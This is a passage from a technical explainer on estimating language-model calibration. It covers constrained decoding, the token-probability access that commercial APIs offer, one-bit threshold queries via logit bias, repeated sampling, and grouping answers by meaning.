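Researchers can also fit a model to several features of a reply instead of choosing one average. *TRACE* (2026) trains a logistic regression on labelled answers, using each answer's length and several measures of uncertainty in its token distributions. The regression estimates the probability that an answer is correct, which is the probability that calibration needs, but it requires the token distributions and not only the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

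Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true and renormalise the probabilities of "True" and "False", as Guo, Zhang and colleagues did for trivia answers. Different wordings of the answer then no longer split the probability. In the mathematical study, this score had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean over the answer in 12 of the 15 combinations, but a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean over the whole reply in only three. Adding the question to the end of the original reply, instead of sending the problem and solution again in a new prompt, gave similar calibration with 88% fewer extra tokens to process.

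### Forcing the model to write a label

Constrained decoding prevents a model from generating text that matches no label. Before the model generates each token, a program removes every token that can't continue a valid label and renormalises the probabilities of the rest.

This amounts to renormalising at every branch of the label tree, so the results can differ from the label probabilities, as they did for the bank's card labels. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that the same distortion affects outputs that must follow a formal grammar. In the alarm example, the difference is small:

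| Label | Renormalised once, over whole labels | Constrained token by token |
|---|---|---|
| alarm_set | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| alarm_query | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| calendar_set | 0.100 | 0.111 |

The general formula for the constrained probability is

P_constrained(label) = P(label | prompt) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_m)

where m is the number of tokens in the label and Z_i is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i. The first token can be "alarm", with probability 0.40, or "calendar", with 0.05, so Z_1 is 0.45. After "alarm", the allowed tokens "_set" and "_query" have a total of 0.90, and after "calendar", only "_set" is allowed, with 0.80. This gives 0.30 / (0.45 × 0.90) = 0.741 for alarm_set and 0.04 / (0.45 × 0.80) = 0.111 for calendar_set. Ordinary renormalisation divides every label by the same total, 0.40. The constrained method divides labels on different paths by different numbers,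 and *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that this changes the ratio between their probabilities.

The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The valid strings are 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. The model gives them equal probability, so each should have probability 1/17 among the valid strings. When the output is constrained to valid strings one digit at a time, the model still starts with 0 half the time, because both first digits are allowed. After a first 0, only zeros are allowed, so 00000 gets probability 1/2 and each of the other strings gets 1/32.

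The constraint rules out tokens that cannot lead to a valid string, but it does not account for how likely the model is to finish a valid string after each allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constrained probabilities are correct at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid string. Otherwise, each token's probability must be multiplied by that chance. In the alarm example, "alarm" leads to a valid label with probability 0.90 and "calendar" with probability 0.80. Multiplying gives weights of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, which renormalise to 0.90 and 0.10. These match the totals for the two alarm labels and calendar_set in the middle column of the table.

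Nie and colleagues measured the distortion for Qwen3-8B on small sets of structured outputs, each with 3 to 24 valid strings. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. The exact correction reduced it to zero. That correction is practical for a list of labels because a program can go through all of them. A programming language has too many valid continuations for this, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate the correction.

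The difference between the two calculations may be negligible with ordinary labels. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared them on five classification datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Averaged over nine open-weight models, both had an accuracy of 72.3% and an ECE of 0.223, and their AUROCs were 0.764 and 0.763. The prompts listed the permitted labels, so the models probably gave the allowed tokens most of the probability at each step, which left little room for the calculations to differ. They can still differ more on individual requests than these averages show.

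Cook and Song also propose scoring only the tokens at which the model has a choice between labels. This skips the forced tokens that inflate a geometric mean, and it reduced the number of decoding steps by 88% to 96% on the three largest label sets. With length normalisation, scoring only these tokens instead of all tokens lowered ECE from 0.213 to 0.185 and AUROC slightly, from 0.759 to 0.754. Replacing the labels with single letters requires only one decoding step, but accuracy fell to 66.7%.

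All these scores require the token probabilities. When Cook and Song kept only the label produced by constrained greedy decoding, they had no confidence scores to evaluate, so they assigned every answer a confidence of 1. ECE was then 0.277, equal to the share of wrong answers.

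## What is lost when an interface returns only text?

Suppose two models answer the same two-option questions with greedy decoding. They choose the same option every time, and 80% of their answers are right. The first model gives every chosen option a probability of 0.80, which results in an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.160 and a log score of 0.50. The second gives 0.99, which results in an ECE of 0.19, a Brier score of 0.196 and a log score of 0.93. An evaluator who receives only the answers gets identical files from both models, so no analysis of those files can show which model is better calibrated.

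Statisticians call a quantity identified if different values of it would produce different data. Calibration error isn't identified here, because greedy decoding on two options shows only which option has more than half of the probability. Any confidence between 0.5 and 1 leads to the same text. Asking more questions wouldn't help, since two models that differ only in confidence would return the same text for those as well.

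Accuracy limits the possible ECE and Brier score. The worst-calibrated model that fits the data has confidence just above 0.5 in its right answers and near 1 in its wrong ones, so its ECE is almost 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The text is compatible with any ECE from 0 to about 0.6 and any Brier score from about 0.05 to 0.40. The log score has no upper limit.

### What an evaluator can still measure

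Accuracy needs only the text and the answer key. The same is true of the share of replies that contain a valid answer, the refusal rate, and the pattern of mistakes, such as how often a model writes alarm_query when the user wants to set an alarm. An evaluator can also reword a question or reorder its options and see whether the answer changes. The following need more than greedy text:

| Measurement or use | Why greedy text isn't enough |
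|---|---|
| Reliability diagram and ECE | Without a confidence for each answer, the evaluator can't sort answers into bins |
| Brier score and log score | Both depend on the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be true |
| Runner-up label | With three or more labels, the text names the top one and leaves the order of the others unknown |
| Confidence threshold | The evaluator can't tell which answers fall below the chosen level |
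| Temperature scaling | Choosing a temperature means comparing log scores, which need the probabilities |

These gaps affect decisions. A bank that sends every answer with a confidence below 0.90 to an employee would send all of the 0.80 model's answers and none of the 0.99 model's. Dividing the 0.99 model's logits by about 3.3 would calibrate it perfectly by lowering its confidence to 0.80. Dividing the 0.80 model's logits by the same number would lower its confidence to 0.60 and raise its ECE from 0 to 0.20.

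Giving every answer a confidence of 1, as Cook and Song did, doesn't help, because both models would then have the same ECE of 0.20.

### What the providers return in late 2026

An evaluator can compute any token probability from an open-weight model, but the provider of a closed model decides what to return. The newest closed models return less than older ones did.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token, and another that adds up to 20 of the most probable alternatives at each position. Because these settings cover only the output, an evaluator can't append a label such as alarm_set to the prompt and get its probability, as they could with an open model. The evaluator can compare single-token labels at the position where the answer appears, but only those among the top 20. MASSIVE, the collection of voice-assistant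 requests, has 60 intents, so at least 40 would be missing for every request even if each intent had its own token.

If the model writes a token outside the top 20, the interface reports its log-probability as −9999. An evaluator should treat this number as a missing value, because a token in 21st place can have a probability as high as 1/21, or about 0.048, while a log-probability of −9999 corresponds to a probability of practically zero.

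Reasoning models have tighter limits. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns token probabilities only when the developer sets its reasoning effort to "none", and the earlier GPT-5 models return an error when a developer requests them. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the settings for token probabilities and temperature unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not allow it either. If the GPT-6 rule also applies to the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's strongest models return no token probabilities.

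For the models that do allow "none", the evaluator gets only the probability of an immediate answer. OpenAI is also retiring older models that researchers used for this kind of work. Fu and colleagues read letter probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on January 14, 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the measurement.

Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the token probability settings among those the service ignores, and the corresponding field in the response is always empty. The request doesn't fail, so a program written for OpenAI's models may run normally and collect no probabilities. Anthropic refers developers to its own interface for several other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for token probabilities.

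Claude 4.7 and later models also return an error for any temperature below 1, which rules out greedy decoding and makes each answer a random draw from the model's distribution. One draw per question carries some information about the probabilities, but it doesn't identify calibration error either. With one draw, the 0.80 model is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions and the 0.99 model on 79%. But a model that is always certain and right on 68% of questions would produce the same kind of data as the 0.80 model. Drawing several answers per question can help.

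In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained how to get token probabilities from Gemini models, again with up to 20 alternatives per position. Its example classified a comment about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. Google seems to have withdrawn this feature from the Gemini 3 models, but the evidence comes from its developer forum, which is less reliable than documentation. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt reported that the probabilities were missing for those two models but still available for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reply described this as intended for all 3.X models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests for token probabilities had stopped working that day. Evaluators who save the probabilities along with the answers will still have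 them if access is withdrawn.

### Asking whether a probability exceeds a threshold

Some interfaces that hide probabilities still let the user change them. OpenAI's reference describes the logit_bias setting, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. Plaud and colleagues use this setting to learn whether a hidden probability is above or below a threshold they choose. They call this one-bit threshold access.

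The method needs a question with two single-token answers, such as A for "true" and B for "false". Let S be the probability of "true" after renormalisation over the two letters, and let z_true and z_false be the letters' logits. Then

S ≥ t exactly when z_true − z_false ≥ ln(t / (1 − t)).

The evaluator subtracts ln(t / (1 − t)) from the logit of the letter for "true" and decodes greedily. The model then outputs that letter only if S is at least t.

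For a threshold of 0.9, the evaluator subtracts 2.20 from the logit for "true". When both models from the start of this section judge a statement to be true, the 0.80 model's logit for "true" is 1.39 higher than its logit for "false", so the subtraction changes its answer to "false". In the 0.99 model, the difference is 4.60, so the answer stays "true". A single query therefore distinguishes the two models, even though their ordinary answers are identical.

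Plaud and colleagues also add 50 to the logits of both letters to stop the model from writing anything else, which doesn't affect the comparison between the two. They checked the method with 4,000 queries to four open-weight models, whose real probabilities they could read. Every output was one of the two letters and agreed with the real probability.

The added 50 also forces a model that would normally refuse or generate other text to output a letter, so threshold queries measure label probabilities.

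Repeated queries about a question can locate S to any precision by halving the range each time. Seven queries narrow the range to less than 0.01, but a test of 1,000 questions then takes 7,000 calls. Plaud and colleagues instead allow one query per question, which takes about as many calls as an ordinary evaluation. This leaves each S almost entirely unknown. However, calibration error, the Brier score and the log score are averages over many questions, and an evaluator can estimate an average without knowing the individual values.

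### Estimating calibration error

To compute ECE, an evaluator has to know which bin each answer falls into, but one query shows only whether S is above one edge of a bin. Plaud and colleagues solve this by randomly dividing the test questions into as many groups as there are bins, giving each group its own threshold, and comparing the groups.

Suppose 1,000 random questions get a threshold of 0.8 and another 1,000 get a threshold of 0.9. In the first group, S is above the threshold for 400 questions, and "true" is the correct answer to 320 of those. In the second group, S is above the threshold for 250, and "true" is correct for 210. Since the groups are random, about 40% − 25% = 15% of all questions must have an S between 0.8 and 0.9, including about 32% − 21% = 11% for which "true" is correct. "True" is therefore correct for about 11/15, or 73%, of the questions in this range. The middle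 of the range is 0.85, so the model is overconfident there by about 0.12.

The general formula for a bin with midpoint a is

Δ = mean of (Y − a) × Q in the lower-threshold group − mean of (Y − a) × Q in the upper-threshold group

where Y is 1 if the statement is true and Q is 1 if S passes the group's threshold. In the example, Δ is −0.0200 − (−0.0025) = −0.0175, which is the overconfidence of 0.12 multiplied by the bin's share of 15%. The estimated calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of Δ over all bins. The individual values also show where a model is overconfident (negative) or underconfident (positive), much like a reliability diagram.

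This estimate concerns the probability of "true" rather than the confidence in the chosen answer. It is also noisier than an ordinary ECE, for two reasons. Each threshold gets only a fraction of the questions, and the random errors of the bins add up because the formula takes absolute values. With N questions and M bins, Plaud and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most a constant times

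M³/N + 1/M².

With full access to the probabilities, the corresponding bound is M/N + 1/M². In both bounds, the last term is the error from binning, which shrinks as the bins get narrower. The best number of bins, M, grows like N^(1/5) with threshold queries and like N^(1/3) with full access. For a test with N = 3,270 questions, these expressions come to about 5 and 15.

With the best number of bins, the bound on the mean squared error shrinks like N^(−2/5) for threshold queries and N^(−2/3) for full access, where N is the number of questions. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes about 316 times as many questions with threshold queries and about 32 times as many with full access.

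These are upper bounds, and they assume that the share of true statements changes smoothly with S. In simulations, the error shrank at about the predicted rate with a perfectly calibrated classifier (an exponent of −0.41) and faster with miscalibrated ones. Plaud and colleagues leave open whether a better one-bit estimator exists.

### Estimating the Brier score and the log score

The Brier and log scores suit threshold queries better, because each is a weighted average of simple penalties over all possible thresholds. At threshold t, the penalty is 1 − t if the statement is true but S is below t, t if the statement is false but S is at or above t, and zero otherwise. The evaluator can compute this penalty from the threshold, the correct answer and the result of the query, without knowing S.

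For the Brier score, the evaluator picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1 for each question and doubles the cost. Suppose S is 0.8 and the statement is true. A threshold below 0.8 costs nothing, and a higher one costs 2(1 − t). The average over all thresholds is

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from 0.8 to 1 = 0.04,

which equals (1 − 0.8)², the Brier score for this answer. The estimate for a single question is usually far off, but the average over many questions has no bias. With two options, this Brier score is also the same as the one for confidence in the chosen answer. For the log score, the evaluator divides the cost by t(1 − t) instead of doubling it.

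The random thresholds add variance. For the Brier score, Plaud and colleagues prove that the extra variance is at most 1/(3N), whatever the model's probabilities are. The log score has no such limit. If the model gave probability p to what turned out to be true, that question adds 1/p − 1 − (ln p)² to the variance before division by N. This is 1.4 at p = 0.2 and 78 at p = 0.01. The extra variance of the log score is at most 1/N for a perfectly calibrated model, but it can be far larger for a model that makes confident mistakes.

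Applying their formulas to the two models at the start of this section gives these standard errors for a test of 1,000 questions:

| Estimate | 0.80 model | 0.99 model |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| Standard error, full access | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Standard error, one query per question | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Log score | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Standard error, full access | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| Standard error, one query, uniform thresholds | 0.027 | 0.138 |
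| Standard error, one query, more thresholds near 0 and 1 | 0.032 | 0.099 |

The Brier score loses little precision. The log score of the 0.99 model becomes more than twice as uncertain, because a fifth of its answers are wrong at 0.99 confidence. The last row uses the remedy Plaud and colleagues recommend, drawing thresholds from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. This puts more of them near 0 and 1, where confident mistakes have their effect. It helps the overconfident model and slightly hurts the calibrated one, so it is a reasonable compromise when the evaluator doesn't know in advance which kind of model they are testing.

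### Fitting a temperature without seeing probabilities

An evaluator can use the same kind of log-score estimate to fit a temperature, and one set of queries is enough for every temperature. Changing the temperature moves S and the threshold in the same way, so S stays above the threshold if it was above it before.

With the direct version of this estimate, the evaluator may choose a temperature that is far too high. As the temperature rises, every probability approaches 0.5 and the true log score approaches ln 2, or 0.69, but on any finite set of questions the direct estimate falls to zero. Plaud and colleagues correct this by estimating the difference between the model's log score and that of a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores ln 2 at every temperature.

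The methods were tested on two benchmarks with four post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. BoolQ supplied 3,270 yes-or-no questions. Each MMLU question became four two-option questions, each asking whether one of the original options was correct, for a total of 56,168. To save computing time, the results of the threshold queries were calculated from the models' known probabilities instead of by sending each query.

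With 1,024 original questions for fitting and one query per example, the fitted temperature gave on average over 98% of the improvement in log score that temperature scaling achieves with full access. Reconstructing the probabilities from repeated queries took five or six queries per example to match this. This is strong evidence that one bit per example is enough to fit a temperature, although Plaud and colleagues don't prove that the fitted value converges to the best one.

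The estimates of calibration error were less consistent. Plaud and colleagues compared the threshold estimate with three others that also use a single call: one sampled answer, one step of the reconstruction method, and a confidence stated by the model. The threshold estimate was closest to the ordinary ECE in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved Qwen, whose probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that even one sampled answer approximates them well.

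Plaud and colleagues suggest using the fitted temperature in deployment, since many interfaces let users set the temperature. The model's sampled answers then occur in calibrated proportions, but they can be less accurate. Setting the 0.99 model to its fitted temperature of 3.3 would lower the accuracy of its sampled answers from 79% to 68%. OpenAI's interface also caps the temperature at 2, below the 3.3 needed here.

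A user who wants to act only on confident answers can also use the fitted temperature. The 0.99 model's corrected confidence reaches 0.90 only if its original probability is at least 0.9993. The user can query whether the probability of "true" reaches that threshold and, if it doesn't, whether the probability of "false" does. This lets the user decide whether to accept the answer with at most two queries, without seeing a probability.

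### Where threshold queries work

The method covers only questions with two answers. Plaud and colleagues note that their way of estimating the Brier and log scores doesn't extend to more labels in the same general form. Splitting a four-option question into four true-or-false questions avoids the problem but changes what the evaluator measures. The four probabilities of "true" needn't sum to one, and a model that gave every option 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated, because a quarter of the statements are true.

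The letter assigned to an answer also affects its probability. When Plaud and colleagues swapped the meanings of A and B, the probability of the same answer changed by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral, 20 for Llama, 6 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma. They therefore assigned the letters at random for each question. Random assignment stops a bias towards A from favouring "true" across the whole test, but it doesn't remove the bias from the probability on any single question.

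The greatest practical obstacle to a threshold query is access, because the query needs both an adjustable token bias and greedy decoding. Anthropic's compatibility service ignores the token bias and rejects low temperatures on recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept a temperature setting only when their reasoning is off, and they already return token probabilities in that mode, so a threshold query would add little.

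Threshold queries are most useful with a model that hides its probabilities but accepts both settings. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that gpt-5-chat-latest was such a model. OpenAI's reference lists its shutdown date as July 23, 2026. If a model offers neither token probabilities nor an adjustable bias, the evaluator has to estimate confidence from ordinary replies, either by asking the same question repeatedly or by asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

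## Can repeated sampling recover the probabilities?

An evaluator who receives only text can estimate a model's answer probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. At temperature 1, a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.7 writes it in about 70% of its replies.

Suppose the voice assistant's model replies 20 times to "wake me at seven". Fourteen replies mean alarm_set, including some that read "set an alarm". Three mean alarm_query, one means calendar_set, and two match no intent. The sample frequencies are 0.70, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10. They sum to one without renormalisation because the unmatched replies have their own class. If the evaluator discarded the two unmatched replies, alarm_set would rise to 14/18, or 0.78, and the result would no longer show how often the model fails to name an intent.

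Counting replies also avoids the main problem with string probabilities, because an answer's share of the replies includes every way of writing it. For this reason, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) uses the share of the most frequent of 20 answers as the confidence of models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. When a model reasons before it answers, this share also averages over its reasoning traces.

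The frequencies of sampled answers approach the model's underlying probabilities in cases where an evaluator can check both. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) adjusted six models so that their answers would follow chosen distributions, with 1,000 edits per model. It then compared the probabilities read from each edited model with the frequencies of 100 sampled answers, and the two agreed closely for all six models.

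### The cost of small samples

If an answer has probability p and the evaluator draws k independent replies, the standard error of its frequency is

√(p(1 − p)/k).

At p = 0.9, ten replies give a standard error of 0.095. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 900 replies to a single question. The table shows this error for several sample sizes, along with two other problems that small samples cause:

| Replies | Standard error at p = 0.9 | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Chance of never seeing an answer with p = 0.05 | Average frequency of the top answer when two are tied at 0.5 |
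|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 60% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.071 | 8% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.6% | 0.54 |
| 900 | 0.010 | 0.017 | practically 0 | 0.51 |

If an answer has probability p, the chance that it never appears in k replies is (1 − p)^k. Rare answers therefore take many samples to measure, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out for models that occasionally reproduce their training text. An answer with a probability of 0.01 needs 299 replies for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

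An answer that never appears in the samples gets an estimated probability of zero. If that answer is correct, the log score for the question is infinite, and so is the average over the whole test. *FlashHead* (2026), which estimates token probabilities by simulation, replaces each zero with the smallest non-zero probability observed in the same context. This makes the score finite but dependent on the replacement value. A correct answer that never appeared scores 3.0 if the evaluator assigns it a probability of 0.05 and 6.9 if the probability is 0.001.

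The Brier score stays finite, but sampling noise inflates it. For a label fixed in advance, the expected squared error of the frequency is

(p − y)² + p(1 − p)/k,

where y is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. With ten replies, the second term adds 0.009 at p = 0.9 and 0.025 at p = 0.5. Because it penalises uncertain models more, it can reverse a comparison. Take the two models that were both right 80% of the time but gave their chosen option 0.80 and 0.99. Their true Brier scores are 0.160 and 0.196. With four replies per question, the expected scores are 0.200 and 0.199, so the overconfident model looks slightly better.

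The evaluator can remove this bias by subtracting f(1 − f)/(k − 1), where f is the observed frequency. For questions with two options, two replies are enough, because the corrected score is the share of questions on which both replies are wrong. A model that gives the correct option probability p writes two wrong answers with probability (1 − p)², which is its Brier score. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of this estimate is between 0.011 and 0.013 for the two models.

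ECE has no such simple correction. Suppose a model gives one label a probability of 0.9 on every question and that label is correct 90% of the time, so its true ECE is zero. With ten replies per question, the label's frequency is sometimes 0.8 and sometimes 1.0 by chance, but its accuracy is 90% at every frequency. If each frequency has its own bin, the expected ECE is about 0.07.

### Choosing the most frequent answer

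Evaluators usually take the most frequent answer as the model's answer and its frequency as the confidence, rather than choosing a label in advance. This biases the confidence upwards. If a model gives two labels equal probability, ten replies usually don't split evenly, and the more frequent label averages 62% of the replies.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, prove that the frequency of the most common sampled answer is on average at least as high as the true probability of the most likely answer. They compare this overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. To correct for it, they choose the answer from one half of the replies and measure its frequency in the other half.

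This removes the bias for the chosen answer, but the chosen answer isn't always the most likely one. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the evaluator has ten replies. The frequency of the most common answer among all ten averages 0.65. If the evaluator instead picks the most common answer in five replies and measures its frequency in the other five, the result averages 0.54, because the evaluator picks the less likely answer 32% of the time. That underestimates the highest probability, 0.6, but it is the correct average probability of the answers the procedure selects.

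Both biases shrink quickly on questions where one answer is far ahead, but only in proportion to 1/√k where two answers are close. Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of these biases on five commercial models, using three sets of questions and 50 replies per question. ECE was lower with the split sample in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. A lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate, because the models were overconfident and any method that lowers their confidence makes them look better calibrated. The paper proves that, for overconfident models, the split-sample ECE can be the lower of the two but further from the true value.

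### Temperature and truncated sampling

Frequencies estimate the model's probabilities only if the sampling settings leave those probabilities unchanged. At temperature T, single-token labels with probabilities p_i appear with probabilities proportional to p_i^(1/T). If two labels have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first appears in 94% of replies at a temperature of 0.5 and in 67% at a temperature of 2. The evaluator can undo this by raising each label's frequency to the power T and renormalising. This doesn't work for longer answers, because temperature changes every token's distribution separately.

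Truncated sampling loses information that no later calculation can restore. A common form, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a set value, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If alarm_set, alarm_query and calendar_set were single tokens with probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, a top-p value of 0.85 would keep the first two and raise them to 0.83 and 0.17, and calendar_set would never appear in any number of replies.

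Researchers often generate the graded answer at one temperature and the replies used to measure confidence at another. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) graded an answer generated at a temperature of 0.1 and measured uncertainty from ten replies generated at 1.0. For calibration, the confidence should be the share of the ten replies that agree with the graded answer, which isn't necessarily the most frequent answer among them. Zollo and colleagues generated the replies that they used to measure agreement at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and found no significant difference in their results. This suggests that small changes in temperature matter little, but they tested only one method.

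### Calibration over meanings

Even an exact frequency is only the probability that the model gives an answer. Whether it matches the chance that the answer is correct is a separate question, and Nakkiran and colleagues have studied it in the most detail. They group replies by meaning with a function B, which might put "Paris" and "It's Paris" in one class and "Rome" in another. The probability of a class is

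π(c) = Σ P(text | question), summed over every text that B assigns to class c.

The confidence is the probability of the most likely class. The model is semantically calibrated if, on questions with a confidence of 0.7, this class contains the correct answer 70% of the time.

Base models learn to predict text and never see these classes during training, so it isn't obvious why they should be calibrated over them. The explanation begins with a small change to the model. On all questions with confidence c, multiply the probability of every text in the top class by e^ε and renormalise. If the top class is correct on a share a of these questions, the average log score of the correct text changes by

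ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) × c) − ε × a.

For a very small ε, this is about ε × (c − a). If confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, a slightly negative ε therefore improves the score. The best ε lowers the confidence to 0.6 and improves the log score by 0.023 per question. If c equals a, no value of ε helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any function B, a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes exactly when no adjustment of this kind improves its log score.

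The next step is to assume that training a base model has already made every such improvement that is easy to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports weaker versions of this assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to change the probability of the first token of "Paris" before it has named any city. Let g be the probability that the reply will end in the top class, given the text so far and a candidate for the next token. The adjustment multiplies the candidate's probability by 1 + (e^ε − 1) × g, then renormalises. If "Paris" is the top class, a token that always leads to it has its probability multiplied by e^ε, and a token that rules it out keeps its original weight before renormalising. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this adjustment if it has access to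 g, but not that a model would learn to do so.

They conjecture from these steps that a base model is calibrated when it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes, even if it can't tell which answer is correct. A model can probably do this for the capital of France, but usually not for a long calculation, because it has to do the work before it has a result. The conjecture also assumes that the questions resemble the training data, so a model may still be poorly calibrated on questions built around popular misconceptions. It covers only the top class, because calibrating the whole distribution would require far more adjustments than a model could easily learn.

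### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be difficult for OpenAI's earlier models). Each prompt contained five solved examples that led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after written reasoning. The researchers drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1 and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

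Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger base models were better calibrated. Many post-trained models were badly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

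Reasoning also worsened calibration on the mathematics questions, even in base models, but it made these models underconfident. The most frequent answer to a GSM8K question was almost always correct, although many replies differed from it. If 60% of replies give the right number and the rest are spread over different wrong ones, confidence is 0.6 while accuracy is close to 1. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

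To test the conjecture more directly, the researchers gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to immediately predict the distribution of their own GSM8K answers, in each of the three answer styles. Calibration error was low where the models learned the distribution easily. This supports the conjecture, but the evidence is weak because there were only 15 combinations of model and answer style. The combinations with high calibration error were the ones with written reasoning, plus the smallest model answering in sentences, so some other effect of reasoning could produce the same pattern.

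Work from 2026 also found that post-trained models are often overconfident by this measure. The table gives accuracy and split-sample ECE for the five commercial models that Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions, and PopQA asks about lesser-known people and things.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam ECE | PopQA accuracy | PopQA ECE |
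|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.179 | 10.1% | 0.452 | 39.9% | 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.345 | 20.5% | 0.440 | 50.5% | 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.172 | 15.1% | 0.523 | 50.8% | 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.349 | 6.9% | 0.584 | 40.9% | 0.302 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.512 | 5.3% | 0.675 | 38.9% | 0.474 |

On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent answer had an average frequency of 0.835 but was right only 48.2% of the time, so the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Sampling more replies would give a more precise estimate of that frequency but wouldn't bring it closer to the accuracy. The base versions of these models aren't public, so the table can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from post-training.

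Some researchers use base models to correct the calibration of their post-trained versions. *SupportCal* (2026) builds on the observation that base models are generally better calibrated. It fits a temperature for the post-trained model by comparing it with its base model, without using any correct answers. But Zollo and colleagues found that confidence taken from a base model was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested. That would fit the conjecture, which predicts calibration only for answers that a base model can predict from the question.

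### Errors in grouping answers

An answer's frequency depends on the rule for deciding which replies count as the same answer. For numerical answers, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final number with a program. For trivia, they had another language model, Qwen3-14B, reduce each reply to a short answer and then judge which answers matched, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would be counted together.

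A judge that separates matching answers makes the model look less confident. If it fails to recognise a tenth of the replies that mean Paris, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.81. A judge that merges different answers has the opposite effect. If 40% of replies give the year 1912 and 30% give 1913, treating them as equivalent produces a confidence of 0.70. Separating matching answers can also change which answer ranks first. If 45% of replies name one city but the judge splits them into classes of 25% and 20%, another city named in 35% of replies ranks first. Drawing more replies doesn't reduce any of these errors.

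A judge's decisions can also contradict one another. It may accept "New York" as equivalent to both "New York City" and "New York State" while keeping those two apart. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule for such cases, in which replies are taken in order and each joins the first class whose first member it matches. The result can depend on the order. If "New York" comes first, all three replies form one class, but if "New York City" comes first, "New York State" starts a class of its own.

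How much the grouping rule matters depends on the type of answer. Zollo and colleagues replaced judgments of meaning with plain text matching on their question-answering tasks, which have short answers, and found no significant difference. Grouping is harder when replies are full sentences or differ in detail, such as "in the 1990s" and "in 1994". An evaluator can check the rule by grouping a sample of replies by hand.

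### Semantic entropy

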